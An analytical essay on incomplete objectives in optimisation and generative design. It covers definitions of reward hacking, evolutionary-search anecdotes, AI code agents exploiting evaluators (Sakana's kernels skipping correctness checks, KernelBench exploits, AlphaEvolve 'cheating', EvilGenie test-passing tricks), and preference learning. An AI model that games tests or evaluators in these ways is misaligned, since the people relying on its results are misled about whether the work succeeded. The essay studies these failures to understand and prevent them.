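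The paper also proves that two remedies work under its assumptions. One is to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. This is safe but can't improve the chair, because with stability fixed at 8, the other 4 units are already split in the best way. The other is to let the designer change the proxy as the search proceeds. At (2, 2, 8), one more unit of strength or comfort is worth about 0.35 and one more unit of stability about 0.18, so the right proxy to start with is one that scores strength and comfort. By (4, 4, 4), one more unit of any of the three is worth 0.25, and a designer who checked at that point would stop. The guarantee requires an optimiser that wastes nothing and changes the design slowly compared with how often the designer checks, and she has to know which qualities matter most at each check.

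A program with some grasp of the true preference would sacrifice less. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an AI agent that divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities. If $w_i$ is the true weight of quality $i$ and $r_i$ its weight in the evaluation, the agent behaves as if the weight were

$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers } i\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

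Here $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation, rather than the true preference, governs the agent's behaviour. In the chair example, with every weight equal to 1 and $\lambda=0.5$, the agent would choose (5.33, 5.33, 1.33), and $U$ would be 5.77. An ordinary design optimiser has $\lambda$ close to 1 because it has access to $U$ only through the score.

Wang and Huang prove that such an agent puts too little effort into unscored qualities. They credit the core of the result to the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that agents shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is inevitable, but their theorem only shows that the outcome falls short of the best possible one. A chair worth 5.77 falls short of 6.00 but is still better than the one the designer started with, so the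 shortfall alone doesn't clearly amount to reward hacking.

### What counts as reward hacking

The first formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They study reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions. With designs in place of policies, the definition says that $R$ and $U$ are hackable if there are two designs $x$ and $x'$ such that

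$$R(x)>R(x')\quad\text{and}\quad U(x)<U(x').$$

The chairs (6, 6, 0) and (4, 4, 4) are such a pair. If no such pair exists, improving the score never makes the design worse.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If she rewards only the attic and bedroom, the reward is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another while being worth less to her. If she rewards only the attic, the robot will rank the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together, which are worth twice as much to her. An owner can safely leave things out as long as their combined value to her is no greater than that of the least valuable thing she includes.

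That condition is hard to meet. The main theorem shows that, over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, an unhackable proxy must rank every policy exactly as $U$ does, unless one of the two functions is constant. But for any finite set of policies, some unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to $U$ always exists. This helps a little when engineers are choosing from a fixed list of finished brackets, though they would still have to find the proxy.

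Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". It counts a pair of designs even if no search would ever reach them. It also counts an excellent design that scores badly as equal evidence of a problem, although harm usually comes from a bad design that scores well.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human behaviour. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy does. One of the paper's tests is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars can influence the flow. Among human drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. Self-driving cars that optimised average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic ran freely while the cars behind them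 waited indefinitely. The true reward, which is the negative of total commute time, fell from −2,280 to −57,380.

A score that leaves out a requirement can look good because it correlates with quality among existing designs. In a hardware shop, the stiffer brackets may well be the better ones, because every manufacturer has already made sure the screw holes are right. An optimiser isn't limited to brackets that manufacturers have checked, so if it is scored only on stiffness, it can produce a stiff bracket with unusable screw holes.

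Using average speed as a poor proxy for commuting time is a different error from leaving commuting time out. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats Pan and colleagues' classification of errors as misweighting (the wrong weights), ontological (the wrong quantity) or scope (too narrow a range of situations). Omitting a quality is an extreme case of misweighting, because it gives that quality a weight of zero.

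If the chair (2, 2, 8) is the base, then (6, 6, 0) is reward hacking by the 2024 definition and (5, 5, 2) isn't. By the 2022 definition, the score is hackable whichever chair the search returns. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the 2024 definition and describes it as less strict. That definition also seems more useful for designers, because a customer can compare a new bracket with her current one but not with the best possible one.

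Neither definition measures how bad a result is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, add a scale for this. One end is the baseline value, which is the value people would have had if nobody had deployed the AI agent. The other is the orthogonal value, which is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase falls slightly below the baseline, which is bad but not catastrophic. For a bracket, the baseline might be the value of the old bracket, and the orthogonal value that of a random scatter of plastic. They avoid using the worst case as a reference because an optimiser with an incomplete goal isn't trying to do harm. In the chair example, an enemy who had to use all 12 units would put them into one quality, for a $U$ of 3.46, well below the 4.90 that the incomplete goal produced.

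### Incomplete goals and faulty simulators

Researchers ran into these problems long before anyone defined them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes from people who evolve programs, robots and designs. Lehman, Clune and colleagues picked the best stories from 90 submissions, so the collection shows how scores go wrong but not how often.

Several of the stories involve goals that left out a requirement. In one, an evolutionary algorithm designed an optical system that beat earlier, supposedly optimal designs by a factor of two. The system met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick, because nobody had thought to limit thickness, which, like price, has no natural limit.

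In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would develop legs or move like snakes, but they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, because falling lets a tall body cover ground quickly in a short test.

A third case comes from GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software. Researchers gave it a broken sorting program, along with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed the tests because it had nothing out of order.

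The aircraft example failed for a different reason, an error in the simulator. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake planes as they land on an aircraft carrier, and almost at once got nearly perfect solutions. His score rewarded low stress on the plane, the cable and the pilot, which is what a pilot would want. But some of the evolved programs applied a force too large for the computer to store, so its value rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a landing with no stress. Sims found a similar fault when he evolved creatures to jump. Those that knocked two corners of their own bodies together in a certain way triggered an error in the collision code, which threw them into the air.

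The two failures need different remedies. A perfect simulation would still have shown that the 20-metre lens focused light very well, so the team needed to add a requirement on size. Feldt's simulator modelled the physics incorrectly, which another requirement wouldn't have fixed. A real test would expose the fault in the braking software immediately, but it would expose the problem with the lens only if someone objected to its size.

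Lehman and colleagues trace many of the incomplete goals to things that experts know but never say. In one geophysics project, the algorithm inferred underground layers from the echoes of explosions and scored very well on a standard criterion. But it proposed chaotic piles of polyhedral rock, and an expert said that nobody with the slightest experience would consider them a solution. The criterion had worked for geologists because they had never proposed anything so implausible.

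### Programs that exploit their evaluators

Since 2025 the most closely documented cases have come from AI systems that search for better programs. The design is a piece of code, and the evaluator is another program that runs it, checks its answers and often measures how long it takes.

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models and evolutionary search to write GPU kernels, small programs that run operations such as matrix multiplication on graphics chips. Sakana claimed its kernels were 10 to 100 times as fast as those in PyTorch, a standard software library. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found they were bogus. An update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports the company's admission that its evaluator had a memory flaw, and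 that some kernels had used it to skip the correctness check. Sakana had tested the kernels before the announcement and believed the scores.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a set of kernel-writing tasks, lists several common exploits. Some models call an existing library function instead of writing a kernel. The result passes the correctness checks but avoids the task of writing a kernel, so the goal was incomplete. Others write a kernel but never call it, and compute the result with simpler code. Some kernels do nothing and still pass because the evaluator reads the output from reused memory, which presumably still holds a correct answer. This last exploit relies on a bug in the evaluator, much like Feldt's rollover.

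AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, has a language model propose changes to a program and keeps the versions that score best. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies the system to many mathematical problems, reports a "cheating phenomenon" in which the search exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. One flaw was checking a property only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, if a function must never be negative and the evaluator tests it only at every hundredth, the search can find a function that is positive at every tested point but drops below zero between them. Engineers who check the stress in a bracket only at certain points run the same risk. Another flaw was using cheap language models as judges, because their answers were unreliable.

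The user of AlphaEvolve writes the evaluator, and the system cannot alter it. Even so, *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a study in algebraic geometry, found that some apparently perfect scores came from a weak set of tests or a defect in the scoring. The paper concludes that a solution's meaning can't be separated from the tests, the penalties, the rules for breaking ties and the stopping rule.

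Gaps in the instructions also encourage exploits. *EvilGenie* (2025) gives AI systems programming problems and records how they pass the tests. Nine of the problems were ambiguous. In some of these, several answers satisfied the written problem but the tests accepted only one, sometimes an arbitrary one. An honest program could hardly pass such a test, so the test design was partly responsible for the temptation to cheat. Reward hacking was much more frequent on the ambiguous problems.

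The problem persists even when tasks are clear and feasible. The post *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes models that had to speed up realistic software and attacked the evaluation system instead. One defence is a second evaluation that the optimiser can't see. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses this method on thousands of attempts to optimise kernels and algorithms, comparing the quick-to-compute score available to the agent with its results on withheld tasks.

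### Whether the list of requirements ever ends

In his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, argues that no list of conditions would be long enough to make a specification complete. He imagines a device with no mind of its own that can bring about any outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, and he asks for her to be far from its centre. The device does this by making the gas main explode, which kills her and throws her body clear of the building.

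He could add that she must be alive. Then he would have to rule out terrible injuries, and then the deaths of other people in her place. Each condition excludes only the bad outcomes that somebody has thought of, while the device chooses from all the outcomes that remain. Yudkowsky concludes that the list has no natural end, because people judge outcomes by everything they value. The device would be safe only if it shared all the user's standards.

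The same exercise works for a bracket, which shouldn't cut fingers, shed plastic into the coffee, squeak, stain the wall, yellow in the sun or need a tool that nobody owns. A normal specification would include none of these requirements, and a reader could easily add ten more. The argument covers only conditions that people write down, so it leaves open whether a program could learn the same preferences some other way.

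A few rough minimums may recover most of the value, as they did for the chair, but that example had only one omission. In a harder constructed example, the 12 units are divided among 20 equally important qualities, and $U$ is again the sum of the square roots. The best design gives each quality 0.6 units, for a $U$ of 15.49.

| What the designer specifies | U | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|
| A score for 2 qualities | 4.90 | 32% |
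| The same, with a minimum of 0.3 for 9 others | 9.24 | 60% |
| The same, with a minimum of 0.3 for all 18 others | 13.49 | 87% |

Together, the minimums prevent most of the loss in usefulness, even though each is only half of its quality's ideal share, so the reply is right that the numbers can be crude. But forgetting nine qualities still makes the design much less useful, and Yudkowsky's point was about forgotten qualities.

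The result also depends on the form of $U$. In a sum, a quality at zero loses only its own contribution. If the chair's value were a product, like the desirability formula in NIST's handbook, one forgotten quality at zero would make the whole chair worthless. Real objects have some qualities of each sort. A chair can be ugly and still be useful, but a chair that tips over when anybody sits down isn't much use, however comfortable it is.

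The reply is strongest where the design space already excludes many of the designs that would break an unstated requirement. The ST5 software could only draw wire antennas, and a bracket printed from ordinary plastic inside a small outline has few ways to hurt anybody. A dozen conditions may well be enough in such cases. Yudkowsky's device has practically no restrictions on the outcomes it can choose, which is why his user's short list fails so badly. A design optimiser becomes more like that device as people give it more materials, more shapes and a more thorough search.

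### Adding a constraint after each failure

The other reply is that designers don't need a complete list of requirements in advance. They can run the search, see what is wrong with the result, add a constraint and run it again. Most engineers work this way, and the method has a decent record in the anecdotes. Sims let his creatures settle before measuring their speed, which ended the falling. With GenProg, changing the score or banning certain behaviour eventually produced working repairs in every case that Lehman and colleagues describe.

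Correcting the score once is sometimes not enough. Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump and scored them on the greatest height of their centre of gravity. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and some creatures then scored nearly ten times better. They were long poles with a heavy head that toppled over, swinging the foot into the air. In another project, physicists wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists corrected their energy model, the next result violated a different law of physics, and they ended the collaboration.

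All these failures were visible, though. A pole falling over looks nothing like a jump, and Krcah found the trick by watching it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth asks when this process of trying, looking and correcting fails. He writes about advanced AI, but most of his examples involve ordinary products and organisations.

Incentives can lead people to hide problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard. The developers make the software fail silently, so the dashboard improves but customers are no better off. Repeated patching can also hide problems, without anybody intending it, because each round removes only the designs with faults that the designer can see. If she judges brackets from a picture on a screen, she will end up with brackets that look right in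 pictures but may have faults the pictures don't show.

People may also not know what to look for. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI system for a cheap fusion generator, gets one that works as promised and publishes the plans. He never thought to ask whether others could easily turn it into a bomb, and testing the generator would not have prompted him to. People can likewise miss problems that take years to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but laboratory tests of engines couldn't show what decades of lead would do to the population. A bracket that sags over five years would pass any test that lasts a weekend.

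Asking an expert helps only if the designer can recognise one. Wentworth observes that people who know little about software can't easily tell good software engineers from bad ones, and that the same is true in other fields. Sakana had specialists and still needed an outsider to find the fault in its evaluator.

Wentworth considers the objection that organisations hide problems from themselves all the time and the world has survived. He answers that their mistakes have so far been too small to destroy it. This is fairly reassuring for everyday design. If a shelf bracket fails, a few coffee cups break and the owner adds a constraint. An aircraft part has to be right before anybody flies on it, so its designers need to find the missing requirements without waiting for a failure.

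His last reason for failure is that people may not know what they want. He quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who contrasts persuading a man to vote for Alice with helping him work out whether he should. Trial and error is good at persuading him, because votes are easy to count, but it can't help him decide, because no test result shows whether he chose well. Someone furnishing a room can have a milder version of this problem, rejecting one bracket after another as not quite right without being able to name the constraint that would exclude them all.

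## Setting goals and choosing results in generative design practice

Commercial generative design software requires people to know what they want before they have seen any designs. The process that Autodesk and others promoted around 2020 had three steps: state the goals, generate many options and pick the best. Someone who rejects bracket after bracket without being able to say why would struggle with the first step. Choosing from hundreds of options is also hard, and designers usually go through the steps more than once.

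### Davis's case against the three steps

Davis (2020), a former director of research at the office-space company WeWork, predicted that generative design would fail in architecture and gave six reasons. The most important is that architects don't agree on what makes a building good and have no established way to measure it, so their software measures something else. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers scored floor plans on walking times between rooms, which were easy to calculate but, in Davis's view, not particularly important. Newer tools score sunlight and views. Designers who filter the options by such scores optimise for the wrong thing, but if they ignore the scores they have to look through every option.

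Preferences that nobody can write as a formula are harder to add to an optimiser than a missing requirement on a bracket. A designer who sees plastic covering a screw hole can mark that region as forbidden and run the search again, but an architect who finds every generated lobby unwelcoming has no similar constraint to add.

Davis also thinks that comparing options is hard work. He suggests asking a professor whether she would rather mark 100 student essays or write one article. People can skim 100 emails, but comparing 100 buildings properly takes far longer, especially when the options are nearly identical and none is clearly the best. He blames poor software for the hundreds of options, since an algorithm that could tell good designs from bad would show only a few.

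His third main objection is that designers go back and forth. Andrew Heumann recorded architects at WeWork and saw them switch rapidly between a project's broad aims and its details. Clients also change their minds and cut budgets. The three-step process does not let architects return to an earlier step, so after each change they must either start again or abandon the software and edit the plan by hand.

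The other reasons are more practical. Architects had to build a generator for each project, which could take longer than drawing the plans. To save effort, they built simple generators that produced hundreds of similar buildings. Davis also noted that Adobe and Apple weren't selling the process to graphic designers or film editors. The one place he had seen it thrive was flight booking, where a traveller enters dates and a destination and filters the results by time, cost and stopovers. These criteria are all numbers, and they cover most of what a traveller cares about.

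### Allen's reply and Davis's epilogue

In EvolveLAB's *Is Generative Design Doomed to Fail?*, Bill Allen considers cases where an architect can measure what matters. His example is a healthcare client who wants nurses to reach patients faster, so the software should minimise how far they walk. Davis had dismissed almost exactly this measure. Allen runs EvolveLAB, which does generative design for architects, so he had a commercial interest in disagreeing. But both can be right, because a minute's walk matters much more on a hospital ward than in most offices, and an architect can't judge a metric without knowing who the building is for.

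Allen answers the complaint about quantity from experience. He once produced 21 options for a hospital, some with several variants, and says that was as many as he could manage in a working day. Software would at least remove that limit. He is less convincing about how to choose among the results. He argues that scatter plots and similar charts can reveal a clear winner, depending on what the designer measures. But a chart ranks options only on the measured qualities, so it would help with the hospital but not with the lobby.

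Allen accepts that architects don't work linearly, and takes this as a reason to run the software repeatedly. He recommends using the software for narrow problems, with the designer free to override the result. His proposal is more modest than the one Davis attacked, and Davis also wanted algorithms that fit how architects already work.

In May 2023, after ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney had become enormously popular, Davis added an epilogue withdrawing his prediction that generative design was doomed. He kept most of his reasons. The new tools came with a general-purpose model already built by somebody else, and they returned one or four answers instead of hundreds, so their success largely fits his complaints about Autodesk's version. His argument from other creative fields has held up least well. He still doubted that anyone could build a comparable model for buildings, because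 architecture lacks a large collection of digital buildings for training.

### Too many options

Bentley, who evolved the coffee table, gives similar warnings in the second half of his list of pitfalls. He is not an opponent of generative design; he is a visiting professor at Autodesk, and the list appears on its research site. He describes working with the artist Gordana Novakovic, who wanted to depict blood and immune cells in an artwork and had her own idea of how they should look. Bentley offered to let her breed the shapes with an evolutionary program. When she realised that she would have to look through hundreds or thousands of them, she decided to make the cells out of clay instead.

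Bentley also criticises researchers for working to cover the Pareto front evenly, then leaving a designer to "just" choose from it. Few of them observe designers making that choice. He would instead give the designer a small number of good designs, or a few controls that make meaningful changes to a design and always keep it valid. The controls build part of the preference into the design space, much as the ST5 team did when it ruled out branching antennas.

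The last pitfall he describes is reporting scores without looking at the designs. He finds that the design with the best score quite often got it by exploiting a loophole in the scoring, and that a design with a terrible score is sometimes inspired.

*Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (Xu, Martelaro and McComb, 2025) seems to suggest the opposite. In its experiment, participants selected from AI-generated drone designs shown as pictures, as performance figures or as both. Figures alone led to the best selections, which the researchers hadn't expected, and participants tended to prefer conventional, symmetrical drones. Whether the pictures misled people depends on what counts as a good selection. A preference for symmetry is a distraction if a drone only has to fly well and the figures are accurate, but if the buyer also has to like the drone, the pictures contain information that the figures leave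 out. A designer who sees only figures is also unlikely to notice when a design scores well by exploiting a flaw in how performance is measured.

### How designers use the software

In *Generative Design*, Saadi and Yang interviewed six designers who used commercial tools: two mechanical engineers, two industrial designers and two architects. All six described a loop in which they set the goals and constraints, looked at the results, changed the inputs and ran the software again. They then selected a design and refined it by hand. One went through 37 rounds of inputs.

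Designers used some of those rounds to fix an incomplete specification. One realised from the results of an early study that some forces were missing. Another knew to reserve space for a screwdriver. Sometimes designers knew a requirement but couldn't enter it in the software. One wanted a part to survive being shaken and thrown off a building, but could enter only steady loads, and had to enter six for every hole.

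None of the tools had a direct input for appearance, so designers controlled it indirectly by altering the loads, moving the forbidden regions or supplying a starting shape whose silhouette the result would follow. One designer spent a long time adjusting parameters to make a part look obviously computer-generated, because the team wanted to show off its technology. Other companies have also found uses for that look. *TopoStyle* (2026) cites a Razer computer mouse with a perforated shell that reduces its weight and decorates it.

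These workarounds make a written specification harder to interpret. A specification may include a force because the part will bear it, or because the designer liked its effect on the shape. When the interviewer asked one designer whether looks counted, the designer said they did, but only unofficially. Clients and managers expected to hear that the geometry simply followed from the constraints.

The designers also turned down options with better scores. One passed over a part that would have saved a lot of weight because it looked badly machined. Another chose less efficient designs because they would be easier to manufacture. A third wanted more of the weight on the outside of a part, to make it harder to spin, and moved the material by hand because the software had no setting for this. The sample was only six people recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so we can't tell from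 it how common any of this is, but they agreed closely on the overall process despite working in different fields.

### The MIT experiments

Saadi, Chong and Yang (2024) next tested how people balance a goal that the software can measure against one that it can't. In *The effect of targeting both quantitative and qualitative objectives in generative design*, 34 participants worked towards both kinds of goal, once with a generative tool and once without. The qualitative goal concerned appearance. In *User-centered Design Using AI*, aryawu0513, an assistant on the project, describes the tool as a multi-objective optimiser built in Rhino and Grasshopper, modelling software that many architects use.

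Designs made with the tool varied more in appearance and covered a wider range of combinations of the objectives. Participants said they could leave the quantitative goal to the tool and concentrate on the qualitative one. Saadi and colleagues see this as a way to reduce the mental effort of balancing several goals.

The abstract of Saadi's doctoral thesis, *Generative Design Tools* (2024), reports that designs made without the tool performed better on the quantitative goal, by a statistically significant margin. The abstract of the journal article omits this result. The quantitative goal was the only one the tool could measure, and participants had handed it over to the tool.

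The participants may have given up some performance for looks, as the interviewed designers did. If they knew what they were giving up, that would be a sensible use of the tool and a success by the standard of $U$. Or they may have assumed that the tool had taken care of performance and stopped checking, which would be a failure. Either would lower the performance score, so the score can't distinguish them. The greater variety is also ambiguous, since a wider range of designs is useful only if it contains better ones. The experiment tested 34 people in a laboratory, so it is weak evidence of what an experienced engineer would do with the same tool over several weeks.

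### Showing designers the score

People who see a score while they work might start designing for the score. Nath, Jayawardana and colleagues (*Designing Rewards for Rewarding Designs*, 2026) tested this with 353 online participants, who designed chairs using sliders and menus for the legs, arms, dimensions, colours and material. Each person first made chairs they liked, then made chairs to fit an assigned goal, which was cheerful, dependable or unique. In the last phase they kept the same goal, but a score from 0 to 100 appeared after every change. Each phase lasted about five minutes.

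About half the participants saw a score related to their goal, which the researchers had learned from 650 chairs by 120 other people. It starts from the likelihood of a chair $s$ under a goal $g$:

$$L(s,g)=\prod_{c}N(x_c;\mu_{c,g},\sigma_{c,g})\;\prod_{d}\theta_{d,g}(z_d).$$

Here $x_c$ is the position of slider $c$, and $N$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu_{c,g}$ and spread $\sigma_{c,g}$, fitted to the positions earlier participants chose for goal $g$. For each menu $d$, $\theta_{d,g}(z_d)$ is the estimated probability of the chosen option $z_d$. The program takes the logarithm of $L$ and rescales it to run from 0 to 100. The other participants saw a score with the same form but random parameters.

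The learned score measures how closely a chair resembles the chairs other people made. It is highest for a chair with every slider at the average position and every menu on its most popular option, even if nobody ever designed that chair. Averages can also be misleading for hue, which runs in a circle with red at both 0 and 1. If half the cheerful chairs had a hue of 0.02 and the other half 0.98, all of them would be red, but their average, 0.5, would be cyan. The fitted spread would be so wide that hue hardly affected the score. Nath and colleagues acknowledge that bell curves fit colour poorly.

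When participants could see a score, they made about 25 more changes than before, worked faster and spent longer adjusting one feature at a time. Those shown the learned score reached values about 8 points higher on it than the other group reached on the arbitrary score. The group shown the arbitrary score followed it only to a limited extent, and their chairs did better on the learned score, which they never saw. Each person's chairs also became more alike, though much less so than if everyone had copied the top-scoring chair.

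Nath and colleagues conclude that participants used the score when it served their goal and were robust to reward hacking. This is plausible because people have their own idea of a cheerful chair, which an ordinary design optimiser lacks. But participants had little reason to chase a high score, because the researchers paid them by the hour and told them to use the score however they pleased. The result may not carry over to an office where a manager rewards high scores. The phase with the score also always came last, so practice may explain some of the extra speed. The participants were members of the public, not professional designers.

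Participants designing cheerful or dependable chairs rated the learned score as more helpful than the arbitrary one, but those designing unique chairs rated the two about the same. A score based on resemblance is highest for the most typical of the unusual chairs, which is close to the opposite of the goal.

### Preferences that form during the work

A better questionnaire before the search would catch some missing preferences. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, described an architect designing a house. She starts without a complete list of requirements or a definite test for a good house. Working on one part of the house reminds her of other requirements, many of which she already knew, and these gradually turn a vague problem into smaller, more definite ones. The designer who noticed the missing forces had also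 failed to recall a known requirement, and a checklist might have prevented this.

Other preferences depend on information that nobody has at the start. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called problems such as reducing poverty or routing a motorway "wicked", partly because they have no definitive formulation. What planners need to know about such a problem depends on the solutions they are considering. A shelf bracket is a much tamer problem, but its buyer can hardly say how much extra sag she would accept to save 50 grams until she knows that the saving is possible. Similarly, one of Saadi and Yang's designers had no reason to ask whether a limit on thickness was worthwhile until finding that, in some cases, this one limit was driving the whole design.

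In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), Donald Schön describes design as a conversation with the situation. A designer tries something, sees consequences that she did not intend, and may change her aims in response. On this account, some preferences don't exist until an attempt prompts them, so no interview could have collected them beforehand. Bentley has similarly seen that a design that breaks all the rules is sometimes the one the designer was looking for, although she didn't know it until she saw it.

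The difference between a forgotten preference and a new one matters for optimisation. If the preference existed all along, the first $R$ was a poor measurement of $U$. If it formed in response to the options, $U$ itself changed, partly because of which options the software showed. For example, a designer who has looked at forty lopsided brackets may come to like them. It is hard for an observer to tell the two cases apart, because in both a person sees a design and rewrites the brief.

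An early run can be worth doing even if nobody intends to build the result. According to *T-DominO*, architects typically use optimisation at the beginning of a project to explore the problem, and more to communicate than to optimise. One of the interviewed designers begins by running the software without the engineering requirements, just to see what shapes connect the parts. Some programs also learn from the choices a designer makes along the way.

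### A seat bracket and a bridge

The General Motors seat bracket suits the three-step process about as well as any object could. Autodesk reported improvements in weight and strength, the qualities the brief specified. These results don't show what a printed bracket would cost in a mass-produced car.

*Generative Design Takes on the Golden Gate*, an article on the trade site engineering.com, observes that generative design had not yet had a significant impact on mass-produced parts. Its writers gave Autodesk's software a tenth-scale model of the Golden Gate Bridge and asked for the lightest bridge with a safety factor of 2. The software had to keep the deck, the end supports and the tower bases, and it could not put material in the space above and below the deck.

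On the first attempt, all nine finished designs went around the forbidden region and obstructed the channel under the bridge. The writers compared the software to a genie that grants a wish in an unexpected way. For the second attempt, they supplied a large box as the starting shape, but several designs still went outside the region and reduced the clearance. On the third, they enclosed the box in a forbidden shell so that the designs could not go around it.

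That fault was in the brief, and the writers could correct it after seeing the results. The lack of cables, however, was a fault in the design space. The real bridge hangs from cables, but the software could only shape solid material, so adding constraints could not have produced a suspension bridge, just as changing the ST5 formula could not have removed the null from a four-armed antenna. The software also had no setting for symmetry, so the writers exported one design and planned to mirror its better half.

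They did all this for fun and say the software isn't meant for large bridges, so the experiment is a poor test of what engineers can do with it. Autodesk is less cautious about the same example in *The future of making will be powered by generative design*, which claims that the bridge's towers would have gone up in a fraction of the time if its original engineers had had generative tools.

### What separates parts from buildings

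Chris Wilkes, who works in mechanical engineering, commented under Davis's article that people in his field often use generative design. Their software narrows the options, for example to shapes that a given manufacturing method can produce. Davis replied that he could see it working where the constraints are known, performance is easy to define and one algorithm can serve many similar problems.

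A bracket often meets those conditions because whoever designed the seat and the car floor has already made most of the decisions, such as where the bolts go and how much room is left. An architect starting a building still has to make many of the equivalent decisions. Another reader, Reg Prentice, suggested that generative design succeeds in proportion to how much people know about the result beforehand, so a building assembled from a few standard modules might suit it well. By the same reasoning, a car wheel that has to look good may suit it less well than a bracket that nobody sees.

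Engineers can also load a bracket until it breaks and then make another. Adding a constraint after each failure is harder with buildings, because some faults appear only after years of use and few clients will pay for a second attempt.

A building also has to serve many people who do not help write the brief. A reader named Sean, who had worked on design automation at several offices, feared that developers would use the technology to minimise cost and ignore the quality of the building. The software would work well for such a developer because its score would match what he wanted. The tenants would judge the same building by a different $U$, which nobody would have entered into the software.

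## Learning preferences from a designer's comparisons

A tenant who couldn't write a specification for a pleasant lobby can usually say which of two lobbies she would rather walk through. Preference learning uses comparisons like this. A program shows people designs, records which ones they choose and fits a score that would explain the choices. This score is called a preference model, and an optimiser can search for designs that do well on it.

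People's ratings drift, even though a rating out of ten seems to contain more information than a simple choice. If someone gives the first bracket a 7, her rating of the tenth depends partly on that 7. Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, partly blame this anchoring for the weak agreement that earlier studies found among chemists who rated molecules one after another. They asked chemists to choose between two molecules instead. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) uses the example of avocado toast, which is hard to score but fairly easy to compare with another slice. However, each comparison requires the person to eat more toast.

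In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) compared ratings with choices as people adjusted the colours of photographs or the wording of news summaries. People who rated one result at a time went through more rounds than those who chose between two, but their satisfaction with the summaries did not differ significantly. The ratings and choices also went to different optimisers, so the type of question may not explain the whole difference in rounds.

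### From choices to a score

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each design a number $u$ and assumes that

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)}}.$$

If the two numbers are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as $u_A$ rises further above $u_B$. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with players in place of designs.

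Suppose a buyer compares brackets A and B four times and picks A three times. If she picks A with probability $p$, the probability of that record is proportional to $p^3(1-p)$, which is highest at $p=3/4$. Solving the formula for the difference gives

$$u_A-u_B=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln 3\approx1.10.$$

If she also prefers B to a third bracket, C, three times out of four, the differences add up to put A ahead of C by 2.20. The model then predicts that she would pick A over C nine times out of ten, although she never compared them. This matters when there are thousands of designs, because nobody could compare every pair.

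Separate numbers for A, B and C don't give a score for a new bracket. To score one, the program makes $u$ a function of the design's features, such as its dimensions, and fits that function to all the choices together. Some programs use a slightly different curve, but the principle is the same. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), for example, uses the normal distribution.

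### What the fit cannot reveal

The scores have no zero point. Values of 1.10 and 0 fit the buyer's choices as well as 101.10 and 100, so the fit can't show whether she would want either bracket in her house. In the first round of Choung and colleagues' study, chemists complained about "plague vs. cholera" pairs, in which both molecules contained parts known to be toxic. A chemist's choice from such a pair shows only which molecule the chemist considered less bad.

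A difference of 1.10 also doesn't show how much the choice matters. One buyer may waver between nearly identical brackets and choose A three times out of four. Or four buyers may choose once each, with three mildly preferring A and the fourth refusing it because its edge would cut her child. Both cases give the same difference, ln 3. The choices also don't show why a buyer preferred a bracket. If A happened to be blue in the pictures, the program may learn to make blue brackets.

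Four answers are also weak evidence of a preference, since someone choosing by coin toss would pick A at least three times with probability 5/16. If the buyer had picked A all four times, the best-fitting difference in scores would be infinite. Programs avoid this by penalising large scores, which also fixes the zero point.

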